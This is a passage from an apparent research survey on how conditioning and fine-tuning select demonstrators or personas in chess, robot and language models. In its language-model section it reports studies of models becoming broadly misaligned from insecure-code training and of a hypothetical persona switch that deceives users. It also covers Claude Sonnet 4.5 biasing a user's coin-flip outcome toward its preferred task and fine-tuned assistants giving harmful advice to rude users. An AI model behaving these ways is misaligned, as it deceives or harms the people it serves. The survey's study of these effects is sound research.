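This may be why the third chess model did not improve on its data. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group rated up to 1500 than in the weaker groups, though they could measure this only in common positions, such as openings. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one.

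The vote seems to matter most in a few critical positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the expected chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Much of that average gain came from a few positions with far larger gains. The share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

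Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect "skill denoising" and distinguish it from "skill selection", where different sources are experts on different inputs. They demonstrated denoising by fine-tuning a language model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of a set of invented facts and was wrong about the rest. At temperature 0, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly, four times as many as any expert could. At temperature 1, it did about as well as one expert.

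Skill selection has a different requirement. For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both in this way only if

E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is the average reward a source would earn on an input, and g is the probability that the input came from that source. Sources must tend to appear more often on inputs where they are better, as they would if strong endgame players reached endgames more often than other players did.

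### One scale of skill or many traits

Karvonen's vector and Maia-2's input both place players on a single scale of skill. Players of equal strength also differ in consistent ways, so selecting a player can involve more than setting a level of difficulty. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a separate copy of Maia for each of 400 people, which raised move-prediction accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. Given 100 games by an unknown player, they could identify the right person 98% of the time by checking whose model predicted the moves best. They could also identify players from their mistakes alone.

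Much of that accuracy came from favorite openings. In a later test without each game's opening moves, the same method identified only 55% of the players. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a network specifically to recognize players, and it identified 95% of them under the same conditions. Among 2,844 candidates, it was right 86% of the time without the openings and 98% with them. Among players rated close to 1900, it was right 92.6% of the time. Since these players had nearly the same rating, the network must have used traits other than overall skill.

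Their results also show how hard it is to define a single demonstrator. When they split a person's games as White by whether the person opened with a king's pawn or a queen's pawn, the network separated the two sets as much as it separated games by two different people.

The best evidence that these traits can vary separately comes from *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia et al., 2025). Omi and colleagues added shared adapters, which are small trainable modules, to a version of Maia and learned a style vector of 256 numbers for each of 47,864 players. The vector determines how strongly each adapter affects the moves. When they fitted a new vector to 100 of a player's games and found the closest match, they identified the right player 94.4% of the time.

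Skill varies smoothly in this space. Omi and colleagues gradually moved the vectors of weak players toward those of strong players, and the win rate against the strong players rose roughly linearly to about half. The intermediate vectors don't correspond to any player in the data, so this goes beyond selecting a demonstrator.

The researchers could also change one trait at a time. They averaged the vectors of players who made unusually good use of a pair of bishops, subtracted the average of all players' vectors, and added the difference to the vectors of 2,000 randomly chosen players. Those players' models then made more use of the bishop pair, with only modest changes in other traits. The same method worked for danger to the king. Traits can therefore be changed largely separately, so a request for more skill need not bring in all the habits of a particular strong player.

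Personal traits also persist through a game. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, fine-tuned Karvonen's larger network separately for each of ten grandmasters, using about 1,200 to 11,000 of each player's games. On average, a grandmaster's own model predicted 48.3% of that player's moves in new games, while the other nine models predicted 46.6%. The advantage is small, as expected among players who usually find good moves, but it lasted from the opening to the endgame.

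Frisoni and colleagues then joined five of these models into one network, with a router that chooses two of the five at each processing step. Against the lowest level of Stockfish, the combined network scored 15 points more than Karvonen's original network, compared with 11.5 more for the best single grandmaster model. It also beat versions whose component models had trained on random mixtures of the same games. Switching between players therefore worked better than copying any one of them, partly because the players differed.

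They argue that a single network trained on everyone's games blurs individual styles. They used low-temperature sampling in all their matches, which should blur styles further, because favoring the most common moves removes a player's unusual good moves along with their mistakes.

All of these style models received the players' identities during training. Their results show that individual traits are learnable and partly separable, but not that a network trained on anonymous games represents them. Karvonen did train networks on anonymous games, but probed them only for skill and measured only wins and legal moves when testing the skill vector. A further test could check whether adding the vector also changes a trait unrelated to strength, such as the choice between two equally good openings.

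## Robot models: goal images and advantage labels

Unlike the chess archives, robot archives rarely include a measure of skill. They contain demonstrations from both practiced operators and beginners, and some also include experts' corrections and the robot's own attempts, many of them failures. Engineers have to add the labels that users will later condition on. A label might show the finished task, grade each action or name the operator, and this choice largely determines whether conditioning selects a demonstrator.

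### RoboCat: a picture of the finished task

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) trains a 1.18-billion-parameter successor to Gato to control robot arms. The training data cover 240 tasks in simulation and on real arms, such as stacking blocks, lifting fruit and fitting gears onto pegs. The prompt is a single picture of the finished task, instead of the demonstration used for Gato. The model learns by behavior cloning, with an extra loss for predicting the camera image five steps ahead.

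The goal images come from the archive. With hindsight relabeling, any episode, even a failed one, can use its own last frame as the goal. A successful episode can also use the last frame of another successful episode of the same task.

A goal image from another episode shows the finished task but gives almost no information about the operator whose actions the network has to predict. It can rule out demonstrators who never did the task, but it can't favor one operator's way of doing it over another's. An episode's own last frame could reveal a little more, such as an operator's habit of leaving the gripper raised. Bousmalis and colleagues describe the goal image as an example of the solved task rather than a particular state to reach, and they count any valid end state as a success.

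RoboCat learned from reinforcement-learning agents, which moved smoothly and efficiently, and from human operators, who often paused. But the agents worked mainly in simulation and the people mainly on real robots, so the camera image usually shows which kind of demonstrator to copy.

On the training tasks with real robots, the model's success rate ranged from 97% for taking gears off pegs to 17% for building an inverted pyramid. Human operators built the pyramid successfully only 52% of the time. Bousmalis and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on tasks it had not been trained on.

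| New task on a real robot | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Putting fruit in a bowl | 84% | 84% |
| Taking fruit out of a bowl | 64% | 72% |
| Fitting shapes into matching holes | 6% | 13% |
| Taking the shapes out | 70% | 82% |
| Lifting a gear with a new three-fingered hand | 56% | 86% |

No demonstrator in the original archive had used the three-fingered hand, so fine-tuning probably built on a general ability to handle objects, as with Gato's block stacking.

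In another experiment, Bousmalis and colleagues trained a limited version of RoboCat only on episodes from reinforcement-learning agents. They then fine-tuned it on either agent episodes or human demonstrations of a task it had never managed before, stacking a blue block on a green one. It succeeded 63% of the time with 100 agent episodes and 82% with 100 human demonstrations. With 500 episodes, the rates were 84% and 88%. If fine-tuning worked by selecting a demonstrator the network had already learned to imitate, the agent episodes should have worked better. This is only modest evidence against selection, because the human demonstrations may have been better training data.

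### Retraining on the robot's own attempts

RoboCat can also produce its own training data:

1. People record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task by remote control, and engineers fine-tune the model on them.
2. The fine-tuned robot practices the task, with final frames from the demonstrations as its goals. A separate classifier judges whether each attempt succeeded.
3. A program adds goal pictures to the new episodes, including the failures.
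4. Engineers train a new general model on the old archive, the demonstrations and the robot's attempts.

In a small test, adding the robot's attempts improved performance on all four tasks, compared with adding the demonstrations alone. On most tasks, the new general model at full scale matched or beat the specialists that had collected the data. Blue-on-green stacking seems to be an exception, because the general model succeeded 45% of the time, while the limited version had reached 88% after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations.

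A robot that simply cloned its own attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes. The goal pictures reduce this problem by giving more weight to actions that led to a finished stack. Štrupl and colleagues proved that repeated relabeling of this kind can make a policy worse when chance affects the outcome. Bousmalis and colleagues ran only one round and kept the original demonstrations, so they didn't test for that decline.

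### π∗0.6: labeling each action good or bad

A picture of a folded shirt doesn't show whether the fold was quick and clean or slow, with several dropped sleeves. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) grades the individual actions instead. Its model, a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands.

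The grade is based on the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a value function, a second network that predicts the return-to-go from the current images and the instruction. The reward is −1 for every time step until the task is done, with a large penalty for failure. When success is likely, the value is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of the action at step t is

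A = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t and V is the value function. The first two terms are the rewards over the next n steps and the value of the situation the robot ends up in, and the last term is the value of the situation it started from. Amin and colleagues set n to 50 after pre-training, or one second of movement.

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), the company's own account, explains the purpose of advantage labels using an espresso machine as an example. If the robot grips the coffee holder at a bad angle, it may struggle to insert it later, even though the mistake was the grip. A good value function drops when the robot makes the bad grip, so the label identifies the grip as the bad action.

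The program compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. In pre-training, about 30% of the demonstration data counts as positive. The policy learns by imitation from all the actions, good and bad. At deployment, the input always contains the positive label.

Training hides the label 30% of the time, so the network also learns what operators do on average. The user can then exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of behavior:

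π̂(a | o) ∝ P(a | o) · [P(a | o, positive) / P(a | o)]^β

With β = 1, this is the ordinary conditional policy. If an action has a probability of 40% without the label and 60% with it, setting β = 2 raises its probability to 77%. Amin and colleagues found that high values of β can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they mostly rely on the threshold and use moderate values of β where those help.

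### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues first trained the policy and value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For each task, they fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations, let the robot practice, and retrained both networks on the results. In some practice sessions, an expert took over when the robot made a mistake.

The tasks were making a double espresso, assembling cardboard boxes in a factory, and folding laundry. The laundry task had one test for T-shirts and shorts and another for button-up shirts. The main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour. The baselines included an earlier model trained only by imitation, the new model after pre-training, and the new model after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

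Compared with the last of these, practice more than doubled throughput on espresso and button-up shirts and cut failures by about half. The final success rate was about 90% or higher on every task except the button-up shirts. On boxes, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but rose to twice its starting level after the second.

The T-shirt and shorts test used no corrections. The fine-tuned model was already reliable but slow, so Amin and colleagues raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as positive. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, throughput was 50% higher. In a stricter test, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar faced up, and the robot started from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

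They also used the T-shirt data to train policies with two other methods. Advantage-weighted regression copies good actions and gives bad ones little or no weight, much like filtered cloning. It succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, was stable only when each update was very small, and it also fell far short of the conditioned model. As in the Atari experiments, the conditioned model seems to benefit from keeping the bad examples and labeling them.

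### How advantage differs from return

Suppose a shirt is half folded and the archive's operators take another 60 seconds on average to finish. A novice makes a good grasp but later drops the shirt. An expert makes a poor grasp but recovers quickly. The table gives rewards in seconds.

| | Time left before the grasp | Time left one second later | Advantage | Time actually taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
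| Novice, good grasp | 60 | 50 | −1 − 50 + 60 = +9 | 100 |
| Expert, poor grasp | 60 | 70 | −1 − 70 + 60 = −11 | 40 |

Conditioning on a fast finish favors the expert's poor grasp, while conditioning on a positive advantage favors the novice's good one. The return depends on everything the operator did after the grasp, so it is strong evidence of who the operator was. An advantage measured over one second is mainly evidence about the action. Conditioning on return therefore tends to select among demonstrators, while conditioning on advantage tends to reweight actions.

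Conditioning on a positive advantage label still favors expert demonstrators somewhat, because they make good moves more often. If 60% of an expert's actions and 20% of a novice's are labeled positive, and both supply equal amounts of data, conditioning on a positive label raises the expert's weight from 50% to 75%. But the policy observes only the current images and joint positions, so it can't build up evidence about one operator over an episode and then keep copying that person.

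A positive advantage label is also a reasonable target in any situation, because some actions are better than average even when a high return is out of reach. If a shirt is badly tangled, for example, finishing in 60 seconds may be impossible, and a return-conditioned model conditioned on that target would have to extrapolate.

The value function averages over luck that comes after the one-second window, but luck within the window still affects the label. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between the safe payment of 1 and Paster's first slot machine, which pays 1 half the time and otherwise loses 6. The value before the choice is −0.75, so the safe payment and a winning play are both labeled with an advantage of +1.75. A model conditioned on a positive advantage plays the machine a third of the time, as the return-conditioned model did. The true advantage of playing the machine, averaged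 over wins and losses, is −1.75. To get that number, the program would have to average over many plays before labeling any of them.

During pre-training, Amin and colleagues save computation by subtracting the value from the episode's actual return, without the one-second window. This leaves even more luck in the labels. The value is fixed in a given situation, so a positive label means only that the return exceeded some cutoff. Conditioning on the label is therefore return conditioning with a cutoff that depends on the situation. They report that this works well with large amounts of varied data.

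The label sometimes selects a demonstrator outright. Amin and colleagues mark every expert correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts, and do the same for all demonstrations in the first round of fine-tuning. In those cases, "positive" means that a human expert was in control. When the robot makes a kind of mistake that experts often corrected, asking for a positive action is partly asking for an expert's action. The later gains on T-shirts came without corrections, so they probably came more from reweighting than from selecting the expert.

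### Labels for speed and quality

The next model from the same company, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), uses more detailed labels. They record each training episode's length and its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and mark the segments that contain mistakes. At deployment, the prompt specifies the highest quality, no mistakes, and a duration that only the fastest 15% of episodes for that task achieved. The training data includes weak demonstrations, failures and the attempts π∗0.6 made during practice. Without task-specific fine-tuning, π0.7 matched the specialist versions of π∗0.6, and it had higher throughput on box building and varied laundry.

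To test the labels, Ai and colleagues ranked human laundry-folding episodes by speed and quality. They trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and the whole set, with and without labels. Adding the weaker episodes could make the model worse without labels, but with labels it kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell.

A speed or quality label describes a whole episode, as a return does, so it is also evidence about the operator. A request for top quality probably selects the operators who fold best as well as each operator's best attempts. Ai and colleagues don't separate these two effects.

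The model can also take goal images, but these have a different role from RoboCat's. A second network generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, including the position of the arms and grippers. The image shows how to grip a fridge handle, for example, which the instruction to open the fridge leaves unspecified, so conditioning on the image selects a way of doing the task. The second network also receives the quality labels, so asking for high quality can affect the image as well as the movements.

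In one test, the model did more than copy a demonstrator. Ai and colleagues had it fold shirts with a larger pair of arms that had never folded laundry in the training data. Operators of the smaller robot often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, but the model used a vertical grip, which suited the larger arms better. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for experienced operators trying the task on that robot for the first time.

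### Naming the operator

In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the most direct robot test of demonstrator selection. They released 3,553 hours of demonstrations on 195 tasks, with an anonymous ID for each operator. For T-shirt folding, they added the operator's ID to the written instruction during training, then changed only the ID at test time.

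Operator 0 took 59 seconds per episode on average, while Operator 1 took 205 seconds and folded less neatly. Each row of the table covers ten trials, and a trial that ran out of time counts as 390 seconds.

| Training data | Request | Completed | Mean time | Fold quality (high, medium, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operators, no IDs | Task only | 4 | 302 s | 2, 2, 0 |
| Operator 0 only | Task only | 2 | 369 s | 1, 0, 1 |
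| All operators, with IDs | Operator 0 | 8 | 237 s | 4, 3, 1 |
| All operators, with IDs | Task only | 6 | 247 s | 1, 4, 1 |
| All operators, with IDs | Operator 1 | 5 | 277 s | 1, 1, 3 |

The same network folded faster and more neatly when asked for the better operator. The robot often went back and flattened a partly folded shirt again when asked for Operator 0, which fits the stricter standards in that operator's demonstrations, but moved on more readily when asked for Operator 1. These habits affect the quality of the fold, so copying them is weaker evidence than copying a trait that doesn't affect the result.

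The selection was also incomplete. Operator 1 took three and a half times as long as Operator 0, but naming Operator 1 made the robot only 17% slower. With ten trials per request, the difference between eight completions and five could easily be due to chance.

Training on Operator 0 alone gave the worst results, probably because it left only 19.5 of about 269 hours of data. The network apparently needed the other operators' data to learn how to handle cloth, and the ID could then select which operator it imitated. The persona account of language models is similar.

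The robot's recent movements can interfere with the request. To keep the motion smooth, the model receives the last few actions before it plans the next ones. When Allshire and colleagues increased the number of past actions from one to four, completions under Operator 0's name fell from eight to five. In another task, a robot missed a bottle but carried on to the bin as though it were holding the bottle. This resembles the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues describe, since the model may have treated its own movement as a sign that the grasp had worked.

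Operator IDs are not always available. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates each demonstrator's expertise without skill labels, using a simulated four-legged robot. When all the demonstrators had low expertise, the estimates were less accurate with fewer demonstrators. Such estimates could in principle serve as conditioning labels.

### Do an operator's traits carry over to other tasks?

No published robot experiment appears to have tested whether an operator's style carries over to a task the operator never demonstrated. Allshire and colleagues tested operator IDs only on T-shirts. Ai and colleagues also request top quality on unfamiliar tasks, such as loading an air fryer, but measured the labels' effect only on tasks in the training data.

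The archive that Allshire and colleagues released could support such a test if some operators worked on several tasks. For example, engineers could train one model on all the tasks with operator IDs but leave out Operator 0's box-folding episodes. They could then give the model Operator 0's ID, ask it to fold a box, and check whether the robot redoes unsatisfactory folds more often than it does with other operators' IDs.

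## Language models: quality tags and personas

Text archives also mix good and bad work, so a language model trained on the web with ordinary pretraining learns to reproduce insults, leaked addresses and untidy code along with the good text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the bad text and labeled it, much as robot engineers label poor demonstrations.

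### Asking for good text

Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences, or into lines if it was code. An automatic scorer rated each segment, and they put a "good" marker before segments that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. They then trained the model to predict the text in the usual way, and at test time they started each sample with the "good" marker. They note that this parallels Decision Transformer, with the marker in place of the target return and the sentence in place of the action.

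"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" tested quality tags on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. It used separate models for toxic language, personal information and breaches of Python's style guide. A classifier's average toxicity score was 0.0141 for samples from an ordinary model and 0.0011 for samples from a model trained with tags.

Filtering out the bad documents was the strongest alternative to tagging. It produced the cleanest Python, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. Two methods that gave good segments more weight in training, without tags, barely reduced the bad text. Tagging usually preserved the model's abilities, though it did worse than ordinary training on a test of writing working code.

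The tags worked best when they were used from the start of training. The personal information score, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth.

A tag on one sentence is weak evidence about its author. Suppose 20% of a rude author's sentences are toxic and 1% of a civil author's are, and both wrote equal amounts. One sentence tagged "good" raises the probability that the author is civil from 50% to only 55%. A document of 20 such sentences raises it to almost 99%. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging segments worked much better than tagging whole documents, so most of the benefit probably came from action reweighting, as it did with advantage labels for robots.

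However, some of the effect must have lasted beyond one sentence. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains that for toxicity and personal information, the program prevented the model from generating either marker during sampling, so a sample could run to 128 tokens with a single "good" marker at the beginning. Later sentences stayed clean either because the marker still affected them or because clean sentences tend to follow clean sentences. Both would happen if the model had inferred a civil author, but either could also happen without that inference.

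The scorer computes the tag from the text itself, so luck doesn't mislead the model as it would on a slot machine. Low coverage still might, because the training data may contain few good sentences that follow a very hostile opening. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that drew out bad text. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged models stayed up to ten times better than ordinary ones, but their scores kept getting worse through all ten rounds of the search.

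Korbak and colleagues mention that later work on Google's PaLM 2 reduced toxicity by tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) went further and added a new demonstrator to the archive. Another language model followed a written constitution of values to write short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents. A special marker for the assistant preceded each comment. The comments made up only 0.55% of the training text. Post-training then used 300,000 conversations in which the assistant had the same marker and voice, so the marker works like the operator IDs in the robot experiment.

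They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and gave all of them the same post-training. Models that saw the comments from the start followed the constitution best. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in training, they prioritized truthfulness and justice, while the other models prioritized learning and creativity. Adding the same comments only at the end of pretraining made the model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) but did not improve its choices in the dilemmas. The advantage of starting early, measured by how often a model avoided the risky option, grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one.

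The benefits shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the persona in the comments. Getting the full benefit therefore required both a well-behaved demonstrator in the archive and post-training that connected the assistant to it.

### The persona selection model

Most pretraining text has no quality tag, but post-training can still pick out a character, according to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. They claim that a pretrained language model can already draw on many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its pretraining text. They also claim that post-training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that users of an AI assistant mainly interact with that character.

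On this account, the network is like an author and the Assistant is like a character in the author's story. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt.

In the strongest version of the persona account, fine-tuning is the same as conditioning. Each example is evidence that raises the probability of the characters likely to have written it. The formula is the same as for demonstrator selection, but the result is stored in the network's weights instead of its context. *R²A* (2026) also writes the persona account as a sum over personas, multiplying each persona's probability by the probability of the behavior given that persona. Marks and colleagues think the strongest version goes somewhat too far.

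Their first line of evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects. The best-known example is training on insecure code. In another, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it lived in the 19th century, stating, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. People who used those names mostly lived then, so the training examples are evidence about the character's century.

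Inoculation prompting provides a more controlled comparison. If the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. The persona account explains this easily, because a helpful programmer would also write insecure code when asked.

The insecure-code result is less decisive than it may seem, because careless programmers write insecure code too. If 1% of programmers are malicious and always write it, and 10% of the others write it by accident, only about 9% of insecure programs come from malicious authors. With those numbers, the persona account could also have explained a model that stayed well behaved. The original examples looked more deliberate than ordinary careless mistakes, but to test the account, researchers need to make predictions before they see the results.

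Evidence from inside the network is harder to fit to either view after the fact. Runjin Chen and colleagues found persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector produces the behavior, just as adding a skill vector changed how well Karvonen's chess network played. The model's activity shifts along the same directions whether the trait comes from a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), examples in the conversation or fine-tuning. We would expect this if prompting and training both change the same estimate of who is speaking.

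Christina Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant axis", a direction in a model's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant is at one end, near helpful human professionals. Pushing the activity toward the other end makes the model respond as if it were not an AI. The axis also exists before post-training, when it appears to represent people who resemble the Assistant. Emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant's end and make it behave less like the Assistant. A conversation can therefore change the representation of the character, which is one of the four tests for demonstrator selection.

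Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters. At the other, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might switch characters to serve an aim that none of them has. For example, training might reward a model for answering questions well but denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could play a well-informed character who lies. It could also switch, only for questions about those Olympics, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, which would deceive the user even though no character was lying.

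Some of their own observations don't fit the idea that the model is purely a simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task it likes and one it dislikes. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Before post-training, the network usually gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user. Other researchers have found internal features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these were under 1% of the total.

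### Tracing personas through pretraining

If post-training selects a persona, the model should already represent that persona's traits before post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this with OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. At each of 17 checkpoints, they had the model continue stories about a character who was evil, flattering, rude or funny, and about a character with the opposite trait. They used the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two cases as a vector for the trait.

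Usable trait vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached nearly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant, though the earliest ones pointed in a noticeably different direction from the final ones. Post-training made the model harder to steer toward evil and flattery, mainly during preference training.

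The results were similar in a second model, Apertus, except that vectors for evil extracted during most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion are as accurate before post-training as after it.

These findings support the claim that the traits that make up a persona come from pretraining. They don't establish that post-training selects a whole character, because each vector represents a single trait. Post-training could instead assemble an assistant from separate traits, much as the chess researchers changed a player's use of bishops without changing much else.

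*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests how traits move between characters. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character who had just been insulted began to give subtly harmful advice. In ordinary conversations, the fine-tuned assistant gave harmful advice 16% of the time when users insulted it and never when they stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of rude users.

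In a second experiment, the advisers' body language in the stories implied that they liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, though they never mentioned it and always gave good advice. A model trained on neutral stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 43% of the time. This rose to 66% when the advisers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets and fell to 16% when they seemed to dislike them. Models trained on the stories with advisers who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets also showed a stronger preference for logic puzzles, which were not in the stories.

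The assistant copied some characters more than others. In one dataset, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. In the same situation, the assistant talked about bees in about half of its conversations and crows in about a tenth. When a system prompt told it to be dismissive, the preference reversed. Talking about bees has nothing to do with being helpful, so this is an example of a trait that comes along with a character.

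*Story Imprinting* notes that these results may conflict with the persona selection model. In the training data, the assistant writes a story only when a user asks for one, as any helpful assistant would, so the persona selection model predicts that the assistant's character should not change. The results make more sense if the network learns that helpful people in general have the habit and applies this to the assistant as another helpful person. Training would then change how the selected character behaves but not which character is selected.

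The same method can show whom the Assistant resembles. Researchers wrote stories about two groups of advisers who differed only in whether objects such as mugs and sweatshirts came from elite or less prestigious universities. The Assistant picked up the elite group's verbal habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other group's in 21.7%.

### Alice and Bob

Nobody knows which personas a commercial language model contains or how much weight each one has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, avoided this problem by building a model with a known mixture of two personas.

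The experiment used easy multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by a label, A or B. The questions were the same under both labels. A character named Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses to answer under label B. Another character, Bob, does the reverse. Both begin every reply by giving their name.

The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, a small language model from Google with 1 billion parameters, on 1,500 replies, divided equally between the two characters and the two labels. Afterwards the model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob about half the time, under either label. If they started a reply with one of the names, the model continued as that character.
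2. They trained this model by reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Nothing rewarded either name.

Alice's probability rose to almost 1. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, about what the original model scored before any of this training. Accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero.

In the mixture, accuracy under label B is Alice's probability times her accuracy there, which is zero, plus Bob's probability times his. Reinforcement learning under label A gives Alice all the weight, because she earns rewards and Bob does not, so accuracy under label B falls to zero. The model can't have forgotten the answers, since it gives them when the same questions have label A.

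The model could have avoided the loss by speaking as Alice under label A and as Bob under label B, which would have earned just as much reward in training, but it did not learn to do this. The first stage had taught it to choose between the names in the same way under both labels, so changing that choice under one label probably changed it under the other too. The expert and novice example involved the same shared estimate of who is acting, but here it does harm.

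Barzdukas and colleagues also analyze an ideal version in which the characters stay fixed and training can change only their weights. Each character i has a score ηᵢ, and its weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ). If rᵢ is the character's average reward and R̄ is the average over the whole mixture, then training changes the score at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄)

Suppose Alice earns an average reward of 0.6 and Bob earns nothing. With equal weights, the weighted average reward R̄ is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The paper proves that every character with less than the best average reward eventually loses all its weight.

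Conditioning on success shifts the weights in the same direction. It multiplies each weight by rᵢ/R̄, a change of wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)/R̄. In this example, a single request for a correct answer under label A would select Alice with certainty. When two characters are equally successful, conditioning leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, while this form of reinforcement learning increases the weight of the more common one relative to the other.

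The result held up in several variations. Each row gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| Version | Where the model was rewarded | Where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two kinds of question, no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
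| Characters differ in reasoning language | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the last version, neither character had a name. One reasoned in English and answered only under label A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only under label B. After training with rewards only under label B, the model reasoned in Chinese 95% of the time under label A, up from 40%. The reward never depended on the language, so the language came with the selected character, even under label A, where that character gets nothing right.

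Barzdukas and colleagues also built a mixture of 20 characters, each of whom answered under three of six labels. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character who answered under all three, and accuracy under the other labels fell to zero. Another mixture had characters who answered questions labeled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 shifted weight to characters with later cutoffs, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero because no character in the mixture answered questions from that year and selection could not create one.

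These experiments show that training can work by selecting a character, but their setup favored that outcome. The model had just learned a few clear-cut characters, and in most versions a single word determined which one would speak. Changing the probability of that word is much easier than teaching Bob to answer under label A. Real personas are less distinct, and no single word separates them.

### Personas and demonstrators compared

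A request to a return-conditioned model uses a kind of label that was in the training data. Every step in a Decision Transformer's archive has a return, and every move in Maia-2's archive has a rating. The text that produces a language model's personas usually has no such label, so the model has to infer the character from examples, as Karvonen's chess network had to infer a player's skill from the moves. The tags of Korbak and colleagues and the assistant marker of Minder and colleagues are attempts to supply the missing label.

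Side effects are more likely when a model infers a character from training conversations than when it is conditioned on a toxicity tag, which concerns only toxicity and whatever accompanies it in the training data. The conversations are evidence about everything that affects how the character talks, including things the developers never considered. For example, GPT-4.1's Assistant resembles graduates of elite universities, though nobody chose this. Inoculation prompting works by supplying some of the missing information, in this case an innocent reason for the bad code.

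Returns and ratings also rank demonstrators on a single scale, so a user can sensibly ask for the top of it without knowing anything else about them. Personas have no such order: a sarcastic expert and a patient expert may know equally much, and a developer has to choose between them on other grounds. Many of the characters are fictional, and the Assistant may not match any one source in the archive. In this respect it resembles the blended playing styles that Omi and colleagues created more than it resembles a particular player.

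A network's abilities can also differ from those of the character it imitates. Imitating a weak player made the chess model Maia-2 play badly even though its network still recognized the threats on the board. Alice's refusals under label B are a similar failure in a language model. Marks and colleagues point out that the limit can also be in the network. When an assistant miscounts the letters in a word, the character may be trying to count correctly while the network is unable to.

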